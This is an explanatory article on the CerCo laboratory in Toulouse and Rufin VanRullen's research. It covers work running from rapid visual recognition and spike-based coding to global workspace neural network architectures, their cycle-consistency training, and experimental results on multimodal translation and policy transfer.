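# Global workspace AI and machine consciousness research at CerCo Toulouse

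## The Toulouse laboratory and its path from vision to AI

The Centre de Recherche Cerveau et Cognition (CerCo) is a brain research laboratory in Toulouse, in south-west France. The CNRS, the French national research organisation, runs it jointly with the city's university. Its researchers study the senses and how they combine, memory, object recognition and consciousness. One of them, Rufin VanRullen, builds AI systems modelled on global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, and has written on whether such systems could be conscious. This subject involves three separate claims: that a workspace makes AI work better, that the brain has a workspace of this kind, and that having one makes a system conscious. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

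The American psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in the 1980s. He proposed that the mind consists of many specialised processes, such as those for sight, hearing, memory and speech, which work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. They compete for a shared workspace that can hold very little at once. Whatever enters it is broadcast to all the other processes, and the contents of the workspace at any moment are what the person is conscious of. From the late 1990s the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues turned this into a theory about neurons, in which the workspace is a network of cells with long fibres that join distant regions of the cortex. A weak or unattended stimulus causes only brief activity in the sensory areas, but a stronger one causes sudden, self-sustaining activity across the whole network roughly 300 milliseconds after it appears.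 Dehaene calls this "ignition" and takes it as the mark of conscious access, the point at which a person can report what they saw and use it to decide what to do.

A neural network trained on photographs turns each one into a list of numbers, perhaps a few hundred, that represents its main features. The latent space is the space of all such lists, and in a well-trained network similar pictures lie close together in it. A language network also has a latent space, but its numbers represent different things, so the coordinates alone don't link a picture of a red triangle to the words "red triangle". In 2021 VanRullen and Ryota Kanai, of the Japanese company Araya, proposed a global workspace that would translate between such spaces. VanRullen had by then studied perception for two decades, starting with the question of how the brain sees so fast.

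### Recognition in 150 milliseconds

Michel Imbert, a vision neuroscientist, founded CerCo in 1993 and directed it until 2000, according to Academia Europaea's *Michel Imbert*. CerCo's obituary, *IN MEMORIAM Michel Imbert (1935–2026)* (2026), posted after his sudden death on 19 February 2026, states that he trained first in philosophy and psychology and that his research included how sight, hearing and touch converge in the cat's cortex. The obituary adds that in 1989 he created France's first teaching programme in cognitive science, with courses from epistemology to artificial intelligence. Simon Thorpe, an Oxford-trained researcher who had spent a postdoctoral year with Imbert, moved from Paris in 1993 to help create the laboratory and became its director in 2014, according to his profile, *Simon Thorpe*.

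VanRullen was one of Thorpe's students. He had studied mathematics and computer science in Montpellier, and he received his doctorate in cognitive science in Toulouse in 2000. He then spent two years at the California Institute of Technology before joining the CNRS, where he is now a research director. The dates come from the curriculum vitae attached to *C3-PO*, a robotics programme proposal by VanRullen, Asher and colleagues.

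The puzzle that Thorpe gave his students goes back to a paper he wrote with Imbert in 1989. Some neurons in a monkey's temporal lobe respond selectively to faces or food just 100 to 150 milliseconds after a picture appears. A signal from the eye must cross about ten layers of neurons to reach them, which leaves each layer about 10 milliseconds. Cortical neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second, so each neuron can send at most one electrical pulse, or "spike", before the next layer has to respond.

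In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) tested whether the speed found with monkeys and faces extended to people viewing real scenes. They showed subjects unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each. Subjects had to respond if the picture contained an animal and hold still if it did not. They were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Because reaction time includes the time taken to move the hand, the experimenters also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The traces for animal and non-animal pictures diverged at about 150 milliseconds, so the brain had evidently processed the pictures enough by then to tell them apart.

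That is too little time for signals to travel up and down the visual system very often. Thorpe and his colleagues therefore argued that this kind of recognition must be essentially feed-forward, a single pass from the eye to the temporal lobe. Monkeys were even faster, with a median reaction time of 290 milliseconds on the same sort of task. In *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues*, Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe then mixed colour and black-and-white photographs. Human accuracy fell only from 93.2 to 91 per cent without colour, and the fastest responses came just as early, which fits the idea that this recognition relies mostly on a first, coarse signal without colour.

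Photographs of animals differ physically from photographs of streets, and those differences alone could have separated the traces at 150 milliseconds when averaged over hundreds of trials. VanRullen and Thorpe tested this by having 16 people look for animals in one block of trials and for vehicles in the next, so that the same animal photographs served as both targets and non-targets. The traces still separated at about 150 milliseconds.

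A later experiment bears more directly on consciousness. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes how VanRullen and Christof Koch showed people the letter P for 26 milliseconds, then replaced it with a B or an R for another 26. People consciously saw only the second letter. They had to respond to P as fast as possible, and for about the first 25 milliseconds in which correct responses occurred, they responded as if P had been shown alone. Their behaviour took more than 100 milliseconds longer to match what they reported seeing. VanRullen concluded that the forward sweep is enough to recognise something, but that awareness requires feedback. He proposed feedback as an explanation for the measured delay. The result does not single out global workspace theory. VanRullen discussed it alongside the work of Victor Lamme, whose rival theory ties consciousness to feedback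 within the sensory areas.

### The order of the first spikes

In the textbook account, neurons convey graded information, such as the brightness of an edge, through their firing rate. A rate takes time to measure, so it is hard to see how this could work if each neuron has time for only one spike. Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen (2001) calculate in *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing* that one spike in a 10-millisecond window shows only, with 90 per cent confidence, that the neuron's rate is between 5 and 474 spikes a second. Pooling many neurons helps, but estimating a rate of 100 spikes a second to within 10 would take 281 neurons, all carrying the same signal.

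Their alternative, rank-order coding, relies on the fact that a strongly stimulated neuron reaches its firing threshold sooner. The order in which a group of neurons fires then carries the information. With three neurons, counting how many have fired gives four possible messages (none, one, two or three), whereas the order in which all three fire gives six. With ten neurons, counting gives 11 messages and order gives more than 3.6 million.

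A receiving neuron can detect the order in which its inputs fire with a very simple mechanism. Suppose its connections from A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and each spike that arrives halves its sensitivity to the next. If the inputs fire in the order A, B, C, the total is 3 + (2 × ½) + (1 × ¼) = 4.25. The order A, C, B gives 4, and the reverse order, C, B, A, gives 2.75. With a threshold of 4.1, the neuron fires only for the order A, B, C.

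In a simulated retina, VanRullen found that he could make out many of the objects in a photograph when only 1 or 2 per cent of the cells had fired their single spike. This showed that the code would work but didn't establish that the brain uses it, and Thorpe and his colleagues said in 2001 that hardly anyone had tested it experimentally. In *Analyzing time-to-first-spike coding schemes*, a theoretical comparison from CerCo, Bonilla, Gautrais and colleagues (2022) found that a variant in which only the first few spikes get through, with their order still counting, distinguished a neuron's preferred pattern from random ones much better than the first version did.

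The practical product was SpikeNet, which began as a simulator. In *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, Thorpe and Gautrais ran about 700,000 neurons and 35 million connections on a desktop computer of the time in roughly 15 seconds, because the program skipped silent neurons. VanRullen and others then built a four-layer version that found faces in photographs about as well as the best face detectors of the late 1990s. In 1999 Thorpe, VanRullen and Arnaud Delorme, a fellow student, founded SpikeNet Technology with a licence from the CNRS, according to TMBI's *SpikeNet Technology S.A.S*. Its software was used to detect intrusions at airports and monitor casino games, among other uses, according to *Unsupervised Feature Learning With Winner-Takes-All Based STDP*. By 2017 the firm was the French subsidiary of BrainChip, a maker of AI hardware. That June, BrainChip also took an exclusive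 licence on a newer CerCo algorithm for finding repeated patterns in data. In the press release on the deal, Toulouse Tech Transfer's *De l’intelligence naturelle à l’intelligence artificielle* (2017), Thorpe credits the theses of VanRullen and Delorme with showing him that such networks had commercial potential.

The early face detector had hand-set connections. Timothée Masquelier and Thorpe wanted the connections to form by themselves, so they used spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule that physiologists had observed in real synapses. Under this rule, a connection strengthens when an input spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens when the spike arrives after. Over many pictures, a neuron comes to depend on the inputs that reliably fire first. Strong contrasts produce the earliest spikes, so these inputs tend to mark the salient parts of familiar objects.

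Masquelier and Thorpe (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*, showed a spiking neural network unlabelled pictures of faces, motorbikes and assorted backgrounds in random order. After 20,000 presentations, some of its 20 top-level neurons preferred parts of faces and others parts of motorbikes. A conventional classifier, trained with labels, then used their activity to sort new pictures into the three groups with 97.7 per cent accuracy. The method worked less well on categories whose members vary a lot, such as animals. Kheradpisheh, Ganjtabesh and colleagues (2016), in *STDP-based spiking deep convolutional neural networks for object recognition*, stacked several learning layers and reached 98.4 per cent on handwritten digits and 82.8 per cent on ETH-80, a set of objects seen from different angles. Ordinary deep networks, trained with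 labels and without spikes, already exceeded 99 per cent on the digits. The spiking networks were appealing because they needed only a few tens of examples per category and a few thousand spikes per image.

### Cycles and feedback

By then, VanRullen had moved on to the brain's rhythms. In a 2016 review, "Perceptual cycles", he developed his claim that perception only seems continuous. He writes in his *research topics* that oscillations "discretize sensation", meaning that the brain samples the world in successive moments, like the frames of a film, about ten times a second for vision and somewhat less often for attention. He and his colleagues had reported supporting evidence in 2009, when they found that a person's chance of noticing a very faint flash depended on where the brain's ongoing rhythm was in its cycle just before the flash.

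Some laboratories have replicated the link between rhythm and detection, and others have not. Much of the evidence for a related claim, that attention is rhythmic, comes from fluctuations in people's performance over time. In 2022 Geoffrey Brookshire showed that the usual statistical test cannot distinguish a true rhythm from irregular drift. With a stricter test, he found no reliable rhythm in the published data he reanalysed. Defenders of rhythmic attention replied that the stricter test also misses real rhythms. Perceptual cycles therefore remain an unsettled hypothesis, but the later workspace models do not depend on them.

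Meanwhile, deep learning had taken over the field. In a 2017 essay, "Perception Science in the Age of Deep Neural Networks", VanRullen observed that machines had for decades been far worse than living things at perception, but no longer were. He asked whether this was a threat or an opportunity for people who study perception, and allowed that it might be a bit of both. Engineers have less reason to listen to perception scientists if they can build a system that recognises objects without their help, but the scientists have gained working models of vision that they can take apart and compare with a brain. His group used deep networks to study the brain, and also drew on ideas about the brain to change the networks.

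Predify, from 2021, is an example of the second. Standard image networks of the time were feed-forward, like the sweep that Thorpe had timed in 1996, and small disturbances to an image that people barely notice could ruin their answers. The group's remedy came from predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain constantly predicts the activity of the level below and corrects itself when the prediction fails. Predify is a piece of software that adds this kind of feedback to an existing network. The added connections learn, without labels, to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above it. The network then looks at an image over several time steps instead of one, and at each step every layer updates its activity as follows:

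new activity = β × (input from below) + λ × (prediction from above) + (1 − β − λ) × (old activity) − α × (error gradient)

The first term is the forward signal, the only one in the original network. The second moves the layer's activity towards the prediction from the layer above. The third is a memory term that keeps the activity from changing abruptly between steps. The last term subtracts the gradient of the error, which is the mismatch between the layer below and this layer's prediction of it, and so moves the activity in the direction that reduces the mismatch. The coefficients β, λ and α set the balance between the terms. When λ and α are zero and β is one, the rule reduces to the plain feed-forward network.

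*Brain-Inspired Multimodal Deep Learning* (VanRullen, 2023) lists three well-known image networks that the group converted to use predictive feedback, VGG16, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet18. It reports that they became more robust to random noise, to the blurs and other distortions in the standard ImageNet-C test set, and to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a network. In a follow-up study, the group let networks find their own balance of terms. The networks relied more on predictions from higher layers as the noise grew, as one would hope if the feedback improves robustness. A network with such feedback also responded to illusory contours, the edges that people see where none exist, much as people do. Predictive feedback connects the layers of a visual system, but it gives a network no way to connect what it sees with language or action.

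### The chairs and the GLoW grant

Predify came out of "Deep Learning with semantic, cognitive and biological constraints", a research chair that VanRullen held from 2019 to 2023 at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute. His co-chairs were a computational linguist, two mathematicians and Leila Reddy of CerCo. The chair also covered reconstructing images from brain scans and the first small workspace models. By the end of it, VanRullen's group belonged to a CerCo team named neuro.AI and had largely stopped doing experiments on oscillations. His *main lab page* places the group "at the interface between AI and Neuroscience".

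A second ANITI chair, C3-PO ("Cobots with Conversation, Cognition & Perception"), runs from 2024 to 2028. Cobots are robots that work alongside people. VanRullen shares the chair with Nicholas Asher of the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT, Olivier Stasse of the robotics laboratory LAAS, and Thomas Serre of Brown University. According to VanRullen's slides, *Deep Learning & the Global Workspace Theory*, they want frugal robots whose perception, language and action connect with one another. Serre's ties with the laboratory predate the chair. Masquelier and Thorpe took the architecture of their spiking network from an object recognition model that Serre had built with Lior Wolf and Tomaso Poggio, and in 2020 Serre and VanRullen co-wrote a comparison of brains and deep networks on visual reasoning.

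The European Research Council is the main funder of the work on the workspace itself. It chose VanRullen for an Advanced Grant in its 2022 competition, and the resulting project, GLoW ("The Global Latent Workspace"), runs from 2023 to 2028. Advanced Grants are ordinarily worth up to 2.5 million euros over five years. CerCo's *Rufin VanRullen, winner of an ERC Advanced 2022* explains that the project is motivated by the limits of deep learning models, which perform remarkably well but lack robustness and flexibility and need a great deal of data and computing power. VanRullen likes to compare the 400 million pairs of images and captions used to train OpenAI's model CLIP with the explicit lessons a child receives, which he guesses number far fewer than a million. The comparison is loose, since a child also learns from years of unlabelled experience, but GLoW is partly an attempt to let machines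 learn from that kind of experience too.

VanRullen's *ERC Advanced GLoW* proposes taking networks that have already learned separate tasks or senses and training them to translate between their latent spaces, with as few matched examples as possible. An image that enters the workspace would then connect with relevant words and memories, and words would connect with things seen. This is grounding, which means linking a symbol or representation to what a system perceives, does or remembers. Translation into the modules that control movement should similarly link an object to the actions it allows. Later models would use attention to choose what enters the workspace at each moment, so that the system could work through a problem in steps. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, also lists the task of measuring how well the models correspond to networks in the brain. This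 requires separate evidence, because a workspace could work well in a robot without resembling anything in the cortex.

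## The 2021 design for a global workspace made of neural networks

The simplest way to connect vision with language is to train one system on both. OpenAI did this in 2021 with CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Contrastive alignment trains the two networks together to give a picture and its own caption similar representations, and mismatched pictures and captions different ones. CLIP could then recognise many kinds of picture from a written description alone. This made it plausible that the captions had taught it something about the visual world that pictures could not.

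In Toulouse, Devillers, Choksi and colleagues tested this idea in *Does language help generalization in vision models?* (2021). They compared four networks trained on images and text with several trained on images alone. All had nearly the same architecture, the standard image network ResNet50, but very different amounts of training data. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, TSM from about 120 million short video clips with sound and captions, and VirTex and ICMLM from only about 120,000 captioned photographs. Among the image-only networks, an ordinary ResNet50 learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs and BiT-M from 14 million. Others learned from more than 140 million images, most of them copies altered to make the network harder to fool.

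The group used six sets of pictures, including handwritten digits, house numbers, clothes and birds. They gave each network one, five or ten examples of a category, averaged its representations of them, and checked whether new pictures were closest to the right average. They also checked whether pictures of the same category clustered together without any labels, and how well a simple classifier could sort the pictures using each network's representations. They ran adversarial attacks on some of the networks, using 1,000 photographs. The networks trained with text did no better than the image-only ones on any of these tests. BiT-M had the best results overall, but against the attacks it only matched the ordinary ResNet50.

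In this study, captions did not produce better visual representations than labels, but that doesn't mean language cannot help. BiT-M was trained on 14 million labeled pictures, and some of the labels named the same bird species that appeared in one of the test sets. The study also left out CLIP's best-known ability, recognition from a written description, because an image-only network cannot do it.

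The group also compared how far apart each network placed the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained on both images and text were relatively far from both image networks and language networks, although one would expect them to fall somewhere in between. The group thought this was probably because contrastive alignment trains the two halves of CLIP only to agree with each other. Nothing in this training makes the image network keep details that captions leave out, such as the texture of fur, even if another visual task depends on them. The group predicted that adding training goals within each domain would help.

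### Kanai, Araya and the consciousness prior

In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) had already proposed a design whose main training goal would penalise this kind of loss. The final version of the paper came out in *Trends in Neurosciences* in 2021.

Ryota Kanai, like VanRullen, started out in human vision. He took his doctorate at Utrecht in 2005, worked at the California Institute of Technology and University College London, and taught cognitive neuroscience at the University of Sussex. He then founded Araya in Tokyo and has worked there full time since 2015, according to *Ryota Kanai*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. In *Creating Artificial Consciousness*, an interview with Richard Bright, he said he made the move because he had come to think neuroscience alone was insufficient and wanted to understand consciousness by trying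 to build it. His working hypothesis was that the function of consciousness is imagination, the ability to represent situations other than the present one and learn from them.

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded Kanai's part in the paper. His project, in JST's *Construction of artificial consciousness and its application in real life situations*, aims to create artificial systems "that have conscious experience, intention and will". The paper is more cautious and mostly concerns what a workspace would let a machine do. Its passages on mental simulation cite Kanai's earlier work and reflect his interest in imagination. Araya later developed its own workspace agent, described in *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*.

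The two authors were not the first to connect deep learning with global workspace theory. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, had done so in 2017. A prior, in machine learning, is an assumption that a system starts with before it sees any data. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, assumes that each high-level fact about the world involves only a few variables, much as a sentence about someone eating with a knife and fork connects a handful of concepts and ignores everything else. In mathematical terms, the joint probability of all the variables is a product of factors that each depend on a small subset of them:

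P(S) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … ÷ Z

Here S is the full set of variables, S₁ and S₂ are small subsets, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In Bengio's scheme, attention selects a few elements from a very large unconscious state, and this small "conscious state" guides prediction and action. VanRullen and Kanai called their approach complementary. Bengio had offered new principles for machine learning, while they wanted to specify which existing networks to connect and how to connect them, and to match each part with a brain mechanism.

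### The parts of the workspace

The design starts with two or more modules, which can be almost any networks that have already learned a task, such as recognising objects, understanding text, storing memories, playing a game or controlling a robot arm. Each has its own latent space. A module that only classifies its inputs can still contribute to the workspace, but speaking, moving and forming a mental image require a network that can also run in the other direction, from the latent space to an output. VanRullen and Kanai therefore wanted at least some modules to be generative in this sense.

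The global latent workspace connects the modules through a latent space that belongs to no single sense or task. VanRullen compares its contents to a lingua franca in *Tester nos théories cognitives avec l'Intelligence Artificielle (IA) moderne*. Each module has an encoder that translates from its own latent space into the shared one, and a decoder that translates back. Ten modules would need ten encoders and ten decoders, whereas translating directly between every two modules in both directions would need 90 translators. The workspace should be about as large as one module's latent space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all of them together. With three modules of 100 numbers each, it might hold 120 numbers but not 300. Because of this bottleneck, the system has to select which information enters the workspace.

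The design chooses which modules to connect to the workspace using attention, a mechanism borrowed from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The workspace sends out a query, a list of numbers that represents what the current task requires. Each module produces a key, a similar list that represents what it can offer, and is connected when its key matches the query closely enough. If a driver were looking for a street sign, the query would favour vision. But the driver also has to notice a loud bang from the engine, which matches no current query, so the design gives exceptionally strong or surprising inputs a "master key" that lets them into the workspace whatever the query. The paper compares this to the way a sudden event captures a person's attention.

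The workspace also contains an internal copy of every module's latent space. When attention connects a module, the system links it to its copy, so that a change in either changes the other. When the module is disconnected, its copy can still receive translations, but they don't reach the module.

VanRullen and Kanai's main example is the sight of a tiger. Suppose that before the tiger appears, the current task has connected the vision module to the workspace but not the movement module. The vision module recognises the tiger, and its latent representation passes into the module's internal copy in the workspace. The shared space then broadcasts the representation automatically by translating it into the format of every other module. The internal copy for language now holds the representation of the word "tiger", and the one for movement holds a plan to flee.

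Broadcast makes information available to every module, but only the modules that attention connects use it. Nobody runs yet, because the plan to flee has reached only the internal copy of the movement module, not the module itself. If attention connects the movement module, the plan passes into it and the flight begins. If attention connects the speech module instead, the system says "tiger". This separation lets a visitor to a zoo know that they could run from an animal without running.

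If vision had been disconnected when the tiger appeared, nothing would have entered the workspace at first. The tiger could still have led the attention system to connect vision, either by matching the query or by supplying a master key. Once information is in the workspace, its translations also return from the internal copies to the shared space and modify it, and the activity keeps circulating. VanRullen and Kanai suggest that this circulation may be Dehaene's "ignition".

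### Training by translation and back

A network usually learns to translate from matched examples, such as the same sentence in French and Japanese. Many modules have no such examples. For example, no particular smell goes with a given state of a video game, yet people can easily imagine that a player's situation has begun to stink. VanRullen and Kanai therefore based the training on cycle consistency, a method from machine translation. A sentence translated from French into Japanese and back should come out unchanged, and a network can check this without matched pairs. The method relies on the fact that all languages describe the same world. "Cat" and "dog" lie close together in the latent space of either language, with "machine" further off, so the two spaces should have similar shapes that can be aligned.

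*Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, 2023) later made this precise for two modules, vision and language. Here x is the visual module's representation of a picture, and y is the language module's representation of a caption. The encoders eᵥ and eₜ map x and y into the workspace, and the decoders dᵥ and dₜ map from the workspace back to the modules' representations. A good system should have four properties.

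| Property | What should hold | Needs matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | dₜ(eᵥ(x)) = y and dᵥ(eₜ(y)) = x, for a matching x and y | Yes |
| Contrastive alignment | eᵥ(x) = eₜ(y) if x and y match, and eᵥ(x) ≠ eₜ(y) if they do not | Yes |
| Half cycle | dᵥ(eᵥ(x)) = x and dₜ(eₜ(y)) = y | No |
| Full cycle | dᵥ(eₜ(dₜ(eᵥ(x)))) = x and dₜ(eᵥ(dᵥ(eₜ(y)))) = y | No |

A half cycle takes a picture into the workspace and back to vision. A full cycle takes it through the workspace to language, then back through the workspace to vision. Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors, one for each property. For translation and the cycles, the error is essentially the distance between the result and the target. For contrastive alignment, training pushes the similarity of matching representations towards one and that of mismatched representations towards zero.

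The properties support one another. For example, a system with alignment and half cycles can translate a picture correctly into its caption, even if translation was not a training goal. Alignment means that eᵥ(x) equals eₜ(y) for a matching picture x and caption y, so decoding either one into language gives the same result. The half cycle guarantees that this result is y. This is why Devillers and his co-authors expected plentiful unmatched data to improve translation as well.

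They also used the properties to define a workspace with two modules. It must have contrastive alignment, so that a thing has the same representation whether it comes from a picture or from text. It must also have at least one of the other three properties, because broadcast requires trained decoders. CLIP doesn't qualify because it has only encoders. It can match a picture to a caption, but it has no trained route from the common space back to either module. A system trained only to translate doesn't qualify either, because it may use one space for going from pictures to words and an unrelated one for going from words to pictures.

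The criterion Devillers and colleagues set is easy to meet. It leaves out attention, because with only two modules, and one of them in the workspace at a time, there is little to select. Competition for limited space is half of Baars's theory, and they acknowledged that they had not implemented all of it. CoCa, a model that learns both to match pictures with captions and to write captions, would also come close to meeting their criterion.

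Cycles alone cannot guarantee a correct translation. In a made-up example, the world contains only cats and dogs, and the workspace is a single number. The vision encoder puts a cat picture at +1 and a dog picture at −1. The language encoder puts the word "dog" at +1 and "cat" at −1, and each decoder exactly reverses its own encoder. The vision encoder then turns a cat picture into +1, which the language decoder turns into "dog". The language encoder turns "dog" back into +1, which the vision decoder turns into a cat picture. The full cycle and both half cycles have zero error, but every translation is wrong. A single matched pair, a cat picture with the word "cat", would reveal the mistake.

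Three letters can be matched one-to-one with three numbers in six ways, and in all six, translating a letter to a number and back returns the original letter. Two matched pairs are enough to identify the correct translation. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen therefore trained their system on some matched pairs and much more unmatched data, which makes their version less ambitious than the most hopeful version of the 2021 proposal.

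The hope had some basis, because the shapes of the two spaces carry information that cycle error ignores. For example, in a richer world, a translator that swapped cats and dogs would also put cats next to wolves. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between the latent spaces of different text networks without matched pairs. It combines cycle consistency with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell translated representations from real ones. Two text networks have more in common than a camera and a robot arm do, so this supports VanRullen and Kanai's premise only in an easy case. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) addresses the harder problem of aligning different modalities without pairs.

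### Two other workspaces

Bengio's own group soon built a workspace with a different design, described in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021). They took networks in which every component exchanges information with every other and replaced these exchanges with a small shared memory, divided into slots. At each step the components compete to write into the memory, and an attention mechanism scores their contributions. In one version only the few components with the highest scores may write. All the components then read from the memory and update themselves. This design also reduces computation. Pairwise exchange among 100 components takes 10,000 exchanges, while a memory with eight slots takes only 800 for writing and 800 for reading.

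The bottleneck was useful. In one task the network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls, and Goyal's group scored how well it told the balls apart, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.92 with five slots and 0.35 with ten. With two slots it scored 0.15, worse than with no workspace. Gains on other tasks were modest. In tracking a hidden object through a video, the best workspace version was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 70.8 for an ordinary transformer.

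Competition for access, a part of the theory that the two-module system from Toulouse lacks, is central to this design. But its components are patches of an image or parts of one network, and they learn a shared representation by training together, so the design leaves out the theory's translation step. VanRullen and Kanai needed translation because they wanted to connect networks that had already learned separately.

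Kanai and two colleagues at Araya then argued that a workspace already existed in the Perceiver, which DeepMind had developed for unrelated purposes (Juliani, Kanai and Sasai, 2022, *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*). The Perceiver uses one attention mechanism, cross-attention, to read its inputs into a small internal memory, and another, self-attention, to rework the contents. Juliani, Kanai and Sasai required a workspace to handle a changing set of modules, select among them, hold information over time, and manipulate it. They compared the full Perceiver with versions that lacked one or both kinds of attention.

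Juliani and colleagues used the four quarters of an image as modules, plus one module for the response. In the simplest task the network had to name a digit. When they moved the digit to a different quarter after training, the two versions with cross-attention still named it correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, while the two without it managed at most 8 per cent, which is good evidence for cross-attention. The evidence for self-attention is weaker. When a distracting digit appeared beside the target, the full Perceiver scored 74 per cent, below the 91 per cent of the version without self-attention. The hardest task required the network to remember an instruction and some marked positions, then compute the sum, minimum or maximum of the digits that appeared there. Juliani and colleagues write that only the full Perceiver, at 56 per cent, beat chance, but their results table also lists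 56 per cent for the version without self-attention.

Goyal and colleagues had already distinguished their design from the Perceiver, whose memory repeatedly reads from the inputs but doesn't maintain a separate state for each specialist. Juliani, Kanai and Sasai thought the two architectures were similar enough to have the same advantages. They did not address the kind of representation a workspace produces, which was VanRullen and Kanai's main concern. Other researchers have since put a workspace inside language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes the Global Key-Value Workspace, which improved pretrained models' reasoning. Using only selected components took less computation and kept much of the improvement.

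### Predictions and open questions

VanRullen and Kanai predicted that connecting a module to the workspace would improve it even at its original task, because the connection would ground its representations. They expected the improvement to be greatest in robustness to unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks.

They also expected the system to solve new problems by applying one module's abilities to another module's representations. One useful module would be a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The workspace could use it repeatedly to simulate the results of several plans before acting on any. This process would be slow, like deliberate thought in people, because attention has to recruit the modules one step at a time.

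If the brain has a workspace of this kind, some of its neurons should behave like internal copies. They would prefer one sense, such as vision, but respond strongly to meaning and to the other senses. They could become active without visual input, but only when the whole workspace ignites. VanRullen and Kanai also suggested that these neurons might oscillate at a particular frequency, and that synaesthesia, in which a sound may evoke a colour, might come from overactive translation between the senses.

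The paper leaves open how many modules make a workspace global, and the later two-module criterion settles this only by definition. The paper also leaves open how best to add a module to a workspace that is already running. The new module would need its own internal copy, a way of producing keys, and translations to all the other modules.

The largest gap is in attention. Training for cycle consistency teaches the system to translate, but not to select what is worth translating. VanRullen and Kanai listed several possible training goals, including survival, reward and the system's own progress in learning. Bengio had already explained that successful prediction would not be enough, because the system would attend to whatever is trivially predictable, such as a stationary wall. He thought the reward an agent earns from its decisions should ultimately train its attention. In *An Attention Mechanism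 for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) in Toulouse partly fill the gap with a small selector that uses errors on a classification task to learn which inputs to rely on. Planning several steps ahead also requires a selector that can choose a module for what it will contribute later.

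## What the workspace models can do, and how they compare with the brain

The group in Toulouse first tested its design on Simple Shapes, a dataset of simple computer-generated pictures. Each picture is 32 pixels square and shows one egg, triangle or diamond on a black background, with a random size, position, rotation and colour. Devillers and colleagues made half a million of these pictures and described each one with a list of numbers that specify the shape, which they called proto-language, and an English sentence generated from those numbers. Separate networks had already learned to represent the pictures and the descriptions. The group left these networks unchanged and trained only the encoders and decoders that connect them to the workspace.

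The researchers compared four versions of the model, all of which learned to translate from matched pairs. Two also had contrastive alignment, and so had a workspace by the group's criterion. One version with a workspace and one without also learned from unmatched data through cycles. With cycles, 5,000 matched pairs of pictures and number lists produced translations about as good as 30,000 pairs did without cycles, a sixfold reduction. For English sentences, the reduction was 4.5-fold. On pictures of a simulated factory floor, where only a table changed, it was about sevenfold for number lists and 4.3-fold for sentences.

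The paper's abstract gives these results as 4 to 7 times fewer pairs. Later summaries by CORDIS and VanRullen cite the same paper but give 5 to 10, without explaining the change. The original range is safer because none of the four measured reductions is above sevenfold, and the sevenfold one comes from the point on the curve where unmatched data helped most.

The version without a workspace also needed fewer pairs once it had cycles, so the reduction comes from cycle training, not the shared space. The shared space did help a classifier handle a new type of input. The group trained it to pick the odd one out of three pictures, then gave it descriptions instead. It performed well only when it used a version with a workspace, and its accuracy otherwise dropped considerably, though it stayed above the one in three expected by chance.

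Devillers and colleagues also trained a version with contrastive alignment alone, as in CLIP. A simple classifier using its picture representations named the shape correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent for the full workspace. They then trained both versions on photographs with human-written captions and tested how well each could sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The full workspace reached 55.7 per cent and the CLIP-like version 50.3. This fits the group's earlier suspicion that alignment alone discards visual detail. But the workspace loses detail too. Its visual module was a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet, and such a network normally gets about 76 per cent by itself.

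The group had limited computing power and ran each experiment with shapes and the factory only once. These experiments used only two modules, so there was no competition for access to the workspace, and they tested translation and broadcast but not selection.

The group has released *Shimmer* (ruflab), a software library it calls a "barebones API to build a global workspace". Its components turn each module's data into latent representations, encode and merge these in the workspace, decode them, and train the whole system.

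### Acting on a different kind of input

If a picture and a description of the same scene have the same representation in the workspace, a skill learned from one should also work with the other. Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) from rewards by trial and error. They trained a workspace, froze it, and trained a policy on its representations of one kind of input. Then they tested the policy on the other kind without any retraining.

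In the first task, a simulated robot on a factory floor had to turn towards a table and drive to it. It received either its camera's view or a list of attributes, such as the positions of the robot and the table. At every step it lost points for being far from the table or facing away from it, and it lost 10,000 points for a collision. In the second task, the agent had to move a shape to the centre of the picture and turn it to point upwards. Maytié and colleagues ran each task with a workspace trained on all the matched pairs, and again with one trained on fewer pairs, a quarter of them for the factory task and a hundredth for the shapes task.

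With the full workspace, policies transferred almost perfectly in all four settings and in both directions. With AVAE, an earlier method for the same purpose, they did so only in the shapes task with all the pairs. Policies failed to transfer in any of the four settings with a workspace trained without cycles or with a CLIP-like version.

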